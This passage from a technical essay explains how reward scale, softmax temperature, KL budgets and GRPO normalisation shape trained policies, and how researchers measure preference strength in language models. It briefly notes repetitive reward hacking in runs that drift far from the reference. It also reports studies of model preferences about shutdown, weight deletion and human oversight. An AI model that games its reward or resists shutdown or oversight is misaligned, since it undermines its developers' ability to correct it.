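The formulas so far assume that the developer chooses τ before training and keeps it fixed. A fixed τ acts as a price because each nat of departure from the reference subtracts τ units of reward, so larger rewards justify a larger departure. Some developers instead set a budget, which specifies how far the agent may depart from the reference or how random it must remain, and let the training procedure find the τ that meets it. If the budget is fixed, the reward scale has no effect on the best policy.

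### Why the reward scale cancels

With a budget of K nats, the KL divergence moves from the objective into a constraint:

maximise E[r] subject to KL(π ‖ q) ≤ K

Rewards don't appear in the constraint, so multiplying them by c doesn't change which policies are permitted. Each permitted policy's expected reward is multiplied by c, so their ranking stays the same, as it does for a pure maximiser. The same proof works when the constraint is a minimum entropy.

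A budget still implies a τ. Let π* be the best policy at some price τ, and suppose that its KL divergence is exactly K. Since no policy does better at that price, every other policy π satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ E_π*[r] − τ(K − KL(π ‖ q))

If π is within the budget, the bracket is zero or positive, so π can't get more reward than π*. The agent with a budget therefore behaves like a softmax agent with τ set so that its policy uses the whole budget. Since a softmax policy depends only on r/τ, multiplying all rewards by c also multiplies the implied τ by c.

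Suppose a reference policy chooses each of two options half the time. A policy that chooses the better option 73.1% of the time has an entropy 0.111 nats below the maximum, so its KL divergence from the reference is 0.111 nats.

| Reward gap | Better option at a price of τ = 1 | KL at that price | Better option with a budget of 0.111 nats | Implied τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.001 | 73.1% | 0.1 |
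| 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 73.1% | 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.502 | 73.1% | 3 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.693 | 73.1% | 10 |

An observer who sees 73.1% in the fourth column can infer the developer's budget and which option has the higher reward, but not how much higher it is. A budget above 0.693 nats would not constrain the agent here, because always taking the better option uses only 0.693 nats. The implied τ would then be zero and the agent would be a pure maximiser.

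The relative sizes of reward gaps can still matter when one KL budget covers several prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, their reward gaps are 1 and 3, and the model's average KL divergence may not exceed 0.307 nats. This budget implies a τ of 1, and the better answers get probabilities of 73.1% and 95.3%. Multiplying both gaps by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged. If only the gap of 3 becomes 30, however, τ rises to about 7.3, and the better answer to the other prompt drops to 53.4% even though its own reward hasn't changed. With a fixed τ, that prompt would have been unaffected.

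### Automatic temperature tuning

Haarnoja and colleagues used a budget of this kind to train their four-legged robot Minitaur. Rewards vary from task to task and also grow during training as the robot improves, so a temperature that suits the start may not suit the end. Their agent maximises expected reward while keeping its entropy at each time step, averaged over the states it visits, at or above a minimum. Only the average is constrained, so the agent can act almost deterministically where one action is clearly best and more randomly where several will do.

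The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current τ and adjusting τ:

new τ = τ − λ(H(π) − H_min)

Here λ is a step size, H(π) is the policy's average entropy and H_min is the target. τ falls when the policy is more random than required, which gives reward more weight, and rises when the policy is less random. In the code they adjust the logarithm of τ, which keeps τ positive. They set the target to −1 nat per dimension of the action. For an action between −1 and 1, this is the entropy of a uniform choice from an interval 0.37 wide, a little under a fifth of the full range.

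Their footnote that reward scale is the reciprocal of temperature applies to the older version of the algorithm, where the designer fixes one and tunes the other. In the new version, multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the final temperature by ten, so the ratio of reward to temperature doesn't change.

In tests of the older version at a range of reward scales, three standard simulated robots learned well at scales between about 1 and 10, but a simulated Minitaur needed rewards roughly a hundred times larger. Tests of the new version varied the target entropy instead, and much the same range of targets worked for all four robots. This is indirect evidence that τ adapts to the size of the rewards, since one setting worked for tasks whose best reward scales differed a hundredfold. A direct test would have multiplied one task's rewards by a constant under the new version. On the real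 robot, the method produced a walking gait in about two hours, without a search for the right temperature.

*Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) argues that the algorithm's formula for Q leaves out a term, −τH_min per step, and that the agent may explore too much or too little as a result. Like any constant added to every reward, the term matters only when an episode can end early. The Minitaur robot's actions have eight dimensions, so its entropy target, H_min, is −8 nats. When its policy's entropy is exactly at the target, the entropy term lowers its reward by 8τ per step, and falling over stops this loss by ending the episode. The missing term would add 8τ per step and cancel the loss. It wouldn't restore the effect of reward scale, because it is proportional to τ.

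### KL controllers for language models

The same idea appeared early in language-model training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed that runs with the same KL weight but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target distance and adjusted τ during training:

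e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new τ = τ(1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 6 nats and the model is 9 nats away, the relative error is 0.5. The limit cuts it to 0.2, so τ rises by 2%.

A controller like this takes time to cancel a change of scale. If all rewards become ten times larger, τ must too, which takes at least 117 updates at 2% each. Their runs on writing style had about 1,950 batches, so if the controller acts once per batch, it can catch up early in the run. In a much shorter run, the reward scale would still affect the final model.

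Ziegler and colleagues used KL budgets of 6 and 10 nats for the two style tasks, vivid description and positive sentiment, and fixed KL weights of 0.1 and 0.03 for two summarisation tasks. Even with the fixed weights, the original reward scale had no effect, because they had first rescaled the reward model's scores to a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers. This rescaling would also undo the larger reward gaps that come from more careful labelling.

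Fixed weights remained common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, found that human ratings were best at a weight of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Controllers also had problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run in which the weight started at 0.05 and the reward began to fall midway, because the model had moved so far from the reference that the penalty came to dominate. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used a controller and also discarded every run that ended more than 20 nats from the reference, where repetitive reward hacking tended to appear.

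A fixed budget has an advantage over a fixed price when the developer doesn't know in advance how large the rewards will be. Suppose the reference model's answers have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. At a price of τ, the best policy raises the average reward by σ²/τ and is σ²/(2τ²) nats from the reference. A developer who sets the price and wants to use K nats must therefore choose τ = σ/√(2K), which requires knowing σ. The gain is then σ√(2K). *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy with the same budget can gain more than this in its model, and that the amount of preference data sets a second limit. The paper recommends a budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A thousand times as many comparisons justifies only about 6.9 more nats, whatever the unit of reward.

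### Dividing returns by their range

Another way to remove the reward scale is to keep τ fixed and normalise the rewards. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) did this for DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. They wanted one set of settings for more than 150 tasks, and argue that arbitrary reward scaling shouldn't influence how much an agent explores. They divide returns by S, a running estimate of the range from their 5th to their 95th percentile, and give entropy a fixed weight of 0.0003.

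However, the divisor is never less than 1. In the task's original units, the temperature τ is therefore 0.0003 times S when S is above 1, and 0.0003 otherwise. If the returns span 50 points, τ is 0.015. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises τ to 0.15, so the policy stays the same. If the returns span 0.05 points, the same multiplication leaves τ at 0.0003, so the reward gaps become ten times larger relative to τ. Reward scale can therefore affect the same agent's policy in one task but not in another.

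The limit is meant for tasks where rewards are rare. Until the agent finds a reward, the returns it predicts differ mostly because of errors in its neural networks, and dividing by a tiny range would inflate these errors until they outweighed the entropy bonus. Hafner and colleagues also criticise fixed entropy targets, because they found that agents using them explore slowly when rewards are rare and perform worse in the end when rewards are plentiful. This objection is fair to budgets in general, because a budget keeps the agent equally random whether or not there is anything to gain, whereas normalised returns with a fixed τ let it become less random once one action is clearly better.

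*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) adds this scaling and several related techniques to PPO. The Atari games in its experiments have top scores from 10 points to 89 million. Researchers usually handle this range by clipping the reward at each step to between -1 and 1. The added techniques made little difference to PPO with clipping. They helped PPO a lot without clipping, though it still did slightly worse than plain PPO with clipping. Clipping makes a reward of 10 equal to a reward of 1,000, so unlike a change of scale, it can change which policy is best even for a pure maximiser.

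### Dividing by the standard deviation of a group

Many developers of reasoning models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper, and the algorithm converts their rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*DeepSeekMath* calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Multiplying all rewards by a positive factor c multiplies both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation by c, so c cancels. *DeepSeekMath* applies the KL penalty, with a fixed weight of 0.04, only after standardising the rewards, so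 a correct answer could be worth 1 point or 1,000 without changing the result.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that the division amounts to an effective KL weight of τσ, where σ is the standard deviation. Each question then has its own price in the original units of reward. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the figures for a group of 64 are:

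| Correct answers | σ | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of an incorrect answer | Effective KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.12 | +7.94 | −0.13 | 0.005 |

GRPO therefore removes differences in reward scale between questions as well as the common factor c. If a developer gives 10 points for hard questions and 1 point for easy ones to make the hard ones count for more, the division cancels this weighting because it is done separately for each question.

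Standardising rewards gives each question close to a separate KL budget, but only when the KL weight τ is high. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, the best policy for standardised rewards is 1/(2τ²) nats from the reference, whatever the initial success rate. This is 0.02 nats at τ = 5. At τ = 0.04 the formula gives 312 nats, which can't be right, because a model that raises a 50% success rate to 100% and otherwise follows the reference has moved only 0.69 nats. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) follows the exact policies from round to round. The rewards' standard deviation σ changes as the model improves, so the effective KL weight changes too, and the success rate approaches a level that depends on τ and the reference's success rate. For right-or-wrong rewards σ is at most 0.5, so at τ = 0.04 each exact round would put the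 log-odds of a correct answer at least 50 above the reference's, much further than real training goes.

Reward scale still matters if developers subtract the KL penalty before they normalise. In PPO, they usually subtract the penalty from the reward itself. If they then divide by the group's standard deviation, the algorithm standardises r − τk, where k is the log-ratio of the answer's probabilities under the model and the reference. Multiplying the rewards by c gives cr − τk, which equals c(r − (τ/c)k). The division removes the c outside the bracket but leaves τ/c inside, so a larger c still weakens the penalty relative to the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the division also magnifies a penalty placed inside the reward, by an amount that varies between prompts and over training. Two developers can therefore report the same KL weight of 0.04 and the same normalisation,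 but multiplying the rewards by ten would affect only the model whose penalty was subtracted before normalisation.

Normalisation can also remove the difference in size between two kinds of reward. Suppose all eight answers in a group fail, but four earn a bonus of 0.01 for something minor. The bonus is then the only source of variation, so the four answers that earned it get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, just as if four answers had solved the problem. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that the coefficient on the bonus cancels in such groups, so a developer can't keep the bonus's influence small by making the bonus small.

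### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, consider dividing by the standard deviation a mistake because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, uses only the reward minus the group mean. (It also removes a division by the length of the answer, which had favoured long incorrect answers.) This makes each update proportional to the reward again, but they also set the KL weight to zero, so the reward scale still has no effect on which policies are best.

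| Training procedure | Effect of multiplying all rewards by ten |
|---|---|
| Group division, then a KL penalty | None |
| KL penalty inside the reward, then group division | Same as a tenth of the KL weight |
| No division, with a KL penalty | Same as a tenth of the KL weight |
| No division and no KL penalty | Larger updates, same best policies |

Even without the division, details of the algorithm can effectively rescale the rewards. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers in its group. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its advantages are those of Dr. GRPO multiplied by J/(J − 1) for groups of size J. With a KL penalty and groups of two, switching from Dr. GRPO to RLOO has the same effect as doubling every reward.

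Researchers disagree about how much the division matters. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it as an adaptive step size. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares variants on school-level maths with a billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method. The gain was no larger than the difference between random seeds, and the runs lasted only 80 steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division raised the average score by 0.06 for a model learning to express its uncertainty faithfully.

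Small groups limit the effect. With eight answers and right-or-wrong rewards, 1/σ lies between 2 for an even split and 3.02 when one answer differs from the rest. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports averages of 2.84 for the hardest prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. The prompts differed much more in how often they contributed to an update. The hardest did so in 2.14 steps per run and the easy ones in 5.26, because a group with identical rewards produces no update. DAPO, another popular variant, discards such groups, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026).

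Recent papers combine these choices differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) follows the original GRPO in dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards and including a KL penalty towards a frozen reference. *AgentMath* (2025) keeps the division but omits the penalty to encourage exploration. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and divides by one running standard deviation for all questions, which removes a scale factor common to all of them but preserves the differences between them. It has no separate KL term because the training target already includes the frozen model's answers.

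Other papers still find the penalty useful. In small experiments with models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises departure from the policy that generated the current batch, with a weight of 0.04, and GRPO collapsed without this penalty when rewards were rare. *GuirlVG* (2025) found GRPO sensitive to the KL weight when training a model to locate items on a screen. Training worked best when the weight was proportional to the reward divided by its maximum, a ratio that doesn't depend on the reward's unit. These papers don't show how common each practice is, especially at large companies that publish few details, but they do show that "trained with GRPO" isn't enough to tell whether reward scale had any effect.

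### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n selection needs no training of the language model. The reference model writes n answers, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking matters, so any change to the rewards that preserves their order, not just multiplication by a positive constant, leaves the selected answer the same.

The number n works like a KL budget. If no two answers have the same reward, the KL divergence of the chosen answers from the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 0.19 for n = 2 and 1.84 for n = 16. The divergence is somewhat smaller when the reference can repeat an answer. For example, it is 0.162 nats with three equally likely answers and n = 2. The table compares this case with a KL budget of the same size.

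| Rewards of the three answers | Shares under best-of-2 | Shares under a KL budget of 0.162 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 11.1%, 33.3%, 55.6% | 13.3%, 27.9%, 58.8% |
| 0, 1.9 and 2 | 11.1%, 33.3%, 55.6% | 9.3%, 43.5%, 47.2% |

Multiplying the rewards in either row by ten changes none of these shares. When the middle answer becomes nearly as good as the best one, its share rises substantially under the KL budget but stays the same under best-of-2. An observer can therefore learn something about relative reward gaps from a model trained with a KL budget, but can learn only the order of the rewards from best-of-n.

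### Identical policies from different procedures

Suppose two developers start from the same reference model, which gives two answers equal probability, and use the same reward model, which scores one answer 1 point higher than the other. One developer fixes τ at 1. The other sets a KL budget of 0.111 nats, and the controller settles at τ = 1. Both end training with the same settings, and both models give the higher-scoring answer 73.1% of the time.

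If the reward gap had been 3, the developer who fixed τ would have got a model that gives the better answer 95.3% of the time, while the developer who fixed a KL budget would still have got 73.1%. Reward scale therefore affected behaviour only in the first run, although the two runs produced identical models. No test of the models can reveal this difference, so anyone inferring the size of a reward from such a model needs to know how its developer set τ and whether the rewards were rescaled first.

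## Measuring preference strength in language models

Outsiders seldom know what value of τ a developer used in training, and the developer may not have published the rewards or the reference model. They can still ask the finished model to choose between options and record how strongly it favours one over another. If the model has to answer with a single token, its choices follow the logit rule exactly, and if its weights are public, researchers can read the logits.

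### One-token answers

Before each token, a language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling software divides the logits by the decoding temperature, converts them into probabilities with the softmax rule and samples one token from those probabilities. If a prompt asks for A or B and A's logit is higher by 1, then at a decoding temperature of 1, A makes up 73.1% of the answers that name either letter, the same share as for a reward gap of 1. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest logit. The temperature doesn't change the logits, because the software applies it after the model has calculated them.

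Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that sampling at temperature τ is a random utility model, with the logits as systematic utilities and Gumbel errors of scale τ. The proof is the usual one for human choosers, but with an open-weight model the analyst can read the logits directly and set τ.

The result holds only for a single token. Suppose a model gives answer A 40% of the time and answers B and C 30% each, and B and C share their first token. Halving the temperature lowers A's share to 31%, because the software applies the temperature token by token and the first token shared by B and C starts at 60%. If halving the temperature sharpened the probabilities of whole answers instead, A's share would rise to 47%.

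Even for one token, a logit is not yet a utility in a unit that anyone can interpret. Buchanan and Foster assume that the two are related by

logit(a) = κV(a) + constant

where V is utility in a chosen unit and κ is the number of logits that one unit of utility is worth. The constant is the same for every option in a prompt, so it cancels from the log-odds:

log [π(a) / π(b)] = κ(V(a) − V(b)) / τ

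Choices depend only on κ/τ, so if τ is unknown, utility and error size are confounded in the familiar way. Knowing τ lets the analyst work out κ, but only after choosing a unit for V.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

In June 2026 Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight and five proprietary models, none of them reasoning models. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation and asked for A or B. The returns ranged from 2% to 18% and the standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They modelled the utility of a portfolio as

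V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means that the model avoids risk. One unit of utility is worth one percentage point of expected return, as long as the term in brackets stays the same.

Many language models favour an option because of its label or position, so the researchers presented every pair a second time with the portfolios swapped. Suppose A leads by 1.5 logits in the first order and B leads by 0.5 in the second. The portfolio first labelled A has an advantage of 1, and the label A adds 0.5. Half the difference between the two A-minus-B gaps, 1.5 and −0.5, gives the portfolio's advantage without the label's effect.

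For the open-weight models, they fitted κ and β to these corrected gaps. For the proprietary models, they presented 400 menus to each model in both orders, with 20 queries per menu at temperature 1, and fitted a logit model to the answers. The third column below is calculated from κ. The last column gives the decoding temperature at which each model would respond to a percentage point of return as sharply as Gemma 4 does at temperature 1.

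| Model | κ | Choice of an option worth one unit more | β | Temperature to match Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 81.5% | 0.004 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 74.0% | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 65.3% | 0.003 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 62.0% | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 59.7% | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 59.4% | 0.007 | 0.26 |
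| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 57.7% | 0.003 | 0.21 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 57.1% | 0.005 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 56.2% | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 54.0% | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 52.4% | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 51.0% | 0.009 | 0.026 |

All twelve models avoid risk. Their values of β differ by a factor of nearly four, and their values of κ differ by a factor of 38. We can compare β across models because, like the commuters' willingness to pay, it is a ratio of two coefficients, so κ and τ cancel.

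A model might be offered a choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and one with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. According to the fitted values, the second portfolio is worth 5.1 units more to Gemma 4 and 3.2 units more to Llama 8B. With position bias removed, Gemma 4 should choose it 99.95% of the time and Llama 8B only 53%. At a decoding temperature of 0.026, however, Llama 8B would choose it 99.1% of the time. The small remaining difference comes from Llama 8B's stronger aversion to risk.

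The opposite adjustment, raising Gemma 4's temperature, works less well. At a temperature of 38, its choice between A and B would be as close to even as Llama 8B's, but most of the probability would be spread over more than 200,000 other tokens. The experimenter would have to restrict the output to A or B. Even at a temperature of 1, Llama 70B gives about a quarter of its probability to tokens that name neither option.

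### Whether Gemma cares 38 times as much

We could say equally well that Gemma 4 puts 38 times as much weight on a percentage point of return as Llama 8B does, or that both put the same weight on it and Llama 8B's choices are 38 times as noisy. We can't tell which from the estimates, because they set the utility of a percentage point to 1 for every model. Reading the logits directly doesn't help either. A gap of one logit corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1 only at a temperature of 1, so to treat logits as strength of preference we would have to count that temperature as part of the model.

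Developers can also change κ without intending to change what a model prefers. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 8B to follow a chosen utility function by training it to match the log-odds the function implied for each pair of portfolios, κ(V(A) − V(B)). For a nearly risk-neutral function, they trained three versions with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and the estimates of κ after training were 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99. They had first tied κ to the size of the original model's logit gaps, but these were too small for reliable training at such a low β, so they switched to a constant. They kept the κ = 1 version because it did best on their consistency tests. That version responds to a percentage point of return 26 times as strongly as the original Llama 8B. This ratio came from a search for settings that trained well, so it would be odd to say that the model cares 26 times as much about return.

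The factor of 38 also depends on the prompt and the menus. When the researchers described the portfolios in a more compact format, Gemma 4's κ was 57 times Llama 8B's, and with another wording it was 50 times. Randomly chosen pairs of portfolios gave a factor of 49. They also gave a higher κ for all seven open-weight models, perhaps because logits grow less than proportionally when options differ a lot, as they tended to in the original menus. Gemma 4 was far more decisive than Llama 8B in every case, so the direction of the difference seems secure.

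Asking a model for an explanation before it chooses can also change κ. Llama 8B's κ rose from 0.039 to 0.182 and Qwen 8B's from 0.311 to 0.608, while Gemma 2's barely moved, from 0.249 to 0.260. A κ measured from an immediate answer may therefore be a poor guide to how decisively the same model acts after reasoning.

### Stable rankings and unstable intensities

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether each model's choices were consistent. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk than the other, every model gave it the higher probability. When they compared portfolios in pairs within sets of three, between 86% and 100% of the testable sets formed a consistent order, depending on the model. These tests depend only on which option a model favours, so they don't involve κ.

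Another test concerns intensity. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should leave the log-odds between the original two unchanged. They scored the result as

2 / (1 + exp(|change in log-odds|))

which is 1 if nothing changes and approaches 0 as the change grows. The average scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 8B. They conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the intensity of their preferences is not, and that this affects choices mainly when two options are nearly tied.

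The conclusion is reasonable for each model, but the scores are misleading when used to compare models, because the change in log-odds scales with κ. If we treat each average as a single typical case, the scores correspond to changes of about 2.7 logits for Gemma 4 and 0.16 for Llama 8B. Dividing by κ converts these to 1.8 and 4.2 percentage points of return. By this rough calculation, the irrelevant portfolio changed Llama 8B's valuation more than Gemma 4's, even though Llama 8B had the best score of the twelve models and Gemma 4 the worst.

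The same problem affects the fine-tuned models. Their scores fell from 0.948 at κ = 1 to 0.857 at κ = 2 and 0.496 at κ = 4, which the researchers attribute to greater sensitivity to the details of each option. Part of the fall is arithmetic, since the same disturbance in utility changes the log-odds four times as much when κ is four times as large. That alone would lower the score from 0.948 to about 0.80, so something else must explain the rest of the fall.

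Position bias makes weak preferences hard to measure. Position never determined the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It determined 14% of choices when a model had to trade return against risk, and 42% when the two portfolios had about the same fitted utility.

### Utilities for states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured preferences over a much wider range of outcomes. Their list of 500 includes receiving a kayak, a national carbon tax and an asteroid impact. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, usually ten times per prompt at a temperature of 1, and in both orders. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility m and its own noise, with standard deviation s:

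P(x over y) = Φ((m(x) − m(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The statistical model fitted the choices of larger language models better. Larger language models also chose more decisively, and for the largest, the probability of a cycle (preferring x to y, y to w and w to x) was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues take these results as evidence that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

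As in a logit model, the unit has to come from a convention. If the convention fixes the spread of the average utilities, a higher decoding temperature will produce larger values of s, but if it fixes the typical noise, a higher temperature will shrink the average utilities. In their tests of prompt wording, Mazeika and colleagues aligned the average utilities from different runs before comparing them, and they reported a scale of about −3 to 3. This is compatible with either convention, so it remains unclear whether their utilities contain any information about overall preference strength.

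They repeated the measurement at several decoding temperatures with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the average utilities from different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. This is good evidence that the relative spacing of the outcomes doesn't depend much on temperature, but a correlation can't detect a change that multiplies every utility by the same factor. For example, utilities of 0, 1 and 3 correlate perfectly with utilities of 0, 10 and 30. If halving the temperature had doubled every gap relative to the noise, the correlations would have been just as high.

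Some of their other findings don't depend on the unit. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They find such an exchange rate by looking for quantities of two goods that have equal utility, and the two utilities stay equal when all utilities double. They also report that more capable models have more similar utilities. One of their measures, cosine similarity, doesn't change when all of a model's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number. The other, the standard deviation of an outcome's utility across similar models, would halve if all the utilities halved, so it means little until we know how they fixed the unit for each model.

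Mazeika and colleagues' treatment of position bias can also make preferences look weaker. They add up the choices from both orders, whereas Buchanan and Foster average the logits. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 1 logit but has a bias of 3 logits towards whichever option comes first. It chooses x 98.2% of the time when x comes first and 11.9% when it comes second, or 55.1% overall. That combined share implies log-odds of 0.20 instead of 1. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking A, and combining the orders did improve the fit of their utilities. But a model with a weak preference and a strong bias will also look almost indifferent.

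### Changing the method of questioning

Mazeika and colleagues also translated their prompts, added typing errors and rephrased the question, and got similar utilities each time. All of these prompts still asked for a choice between two outcomes. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested what happens when the method itself changes. The study put 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight, to eight models by five methods:

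- a choice between two outcomes, in Mazeika and colleagues' exact words
- a prediction of how the model would make such a choice
- an offer of points that come with a stated cost, which rises in numbered steps until the model stops taking the points
- the same kind of offer, with the steps described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another

These methods produce scores in different units, so Hung standardised the scores separately for each model and method. This removes any difference in overall strength between models but keeps each model's pattern of preferences, including how large one preference is relative to another.

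Most of the variance that distinguished one model's pattern from another's (87.6%) depended on the method. Random error alone would produce some apparent dependence, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which the method made no difference. The figure averaged 27.8% across these simulations, and the highest was 44.2%.

The 87.6% concerns only the part of the models' patterns that differed, and the patterns were otherwise quite similar. The shared part also depended on the method, and we calculate from the study's variance estimates that about 62% of it was specific to a method.

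Methods that ask nearly the same question gave similar results. The choices correlated at 0.99 with the predictions of those choices, and the numbered and verbal offers correlated at 0.86 with each other. But the choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numbered offers and −0.29 with the verbal ones. Hung acknowledges that an error in the direction of the verbal scale could explain the negative correlation but not the near-zero one. High correlations between differently worded versions of one question are therefore weak evidence that a preference would show up under another method.

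For each outcome, Hung calculated a reliability coefficient, which estimates how much of the measured variation between models would reappear with a new set of methods. It was 0.894 for human oversight but zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and keeping memories between conversations. A zero means that the five methods found no stable difference between the models, though the models may still have preferences about these outcomes. For the whole pattern, doubling the number of repetitions would raise reliability only from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the number of methods would raise it to 0.516.

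Hung's study is a single-author preprint from a short research sprint, and its main analysis covers only five of the eight models because the other three left too many gaps in the data. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, refused 18.4% of the scored questions. When asked directly about exchange rates, it answered exactly zero for every item that could be scored, so those answers don't show which outcomes matter more to it. The 87.6% figure comes from only the five models in the main analysis, although it stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung left out any one model or method.

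### Adding costs and rewards

Hung planned a behavioural test but didn't run it. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models say with what they do. They first asked several Anthropic models, in three slightly different ways, what they would most like to talk about. They then let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room contained letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. Every session began with a tour of the rooms so the model knew its options, and the researchers randomly varied which room held which letters.

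Tagliabue and Dung let language models explore freely, then attached costs and rewards to the options. The idea comes from animal research, where scientists test the strength of a preference by finding out what an animal will give up or endure to satisfy it. Tagliabue and Dung report reliable correlations between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour, though these were stronger for some models and conditions than for others. The models' answers to a separate questionnaire on well-being changed when the researchers altered the prompts without changing their meaning. Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether their methods measure the models' welfare.

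Charging a model credits for the option it prefers can in principle measure the strength of that preference independently of the decoding temperature. Suppose a model values its favourite room 6 units more than the coding room, and values each credit at 2 units. If it has no habit of going to either room, it should choose them equally often when the favourite costs 3 credits more. A higher temperature makes the switch more gradual but leaves the halfway point at 3 credits. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also leaves it there, because willingness to pay is a ratio, here 6 divided by 2. If the credits are hypothetical, a model might pay freely only because it values them little.

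Training with a KL penalty complicates this. Suppose the reference model would go to the favourite room 90% of the time at any price, and the developer trained the model with τ = 1. The reference then adds 2.20 to the log-odds of the favourite room, which moves the halfway point from 3 credits to 4.1. If the developer had doubled all the rewards and kept τ at 1, the halfway point would be about 3.5 credits. The halfway point therefore depends on both the rewards and the reference model's habit, and the habit has less effect when the rewards are scaled up.

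## Is strength relative to noise a fact about the agent?

A halfway point of 3 credits compares two things the agent values, a room and a credit. The reward-to-noise ratio compares a reward gap with the temperature τ, so what we can learn from it about the agent depends on what τ represents. The formula is the same whether τ is the size of the agent's mistakes, the value it places on keeping its options open, the effort of thinking, or a precaution against being wrong about the rewards.

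### Reasons to think that it is

The ratio doesn't depend on anyone's choice of unit, and it fixes the odds of each choice. It also lets us make predictions that a ranking doesn't. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 88.1% of the time. If it follows the softmax rule with the same τ throughout, the log-odds of these choices, 1 and 2, add up to 3, so it will choose A over C 95.3% of the time. From the ranking alone, we could predict only that it will choose A more than half the time.

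We can also predict what the agent will do if we offer it more. If it takes one coin over nothing 73.1% of the time, and each further coin is worth as much to it as the first, it will take two coins over nothing 88.1% of the time and three coins 95.3% of the time. These predictions can turn out false, so the ratio is more than a restatement of the frequencies we have seen.

### Reasons to doubt it

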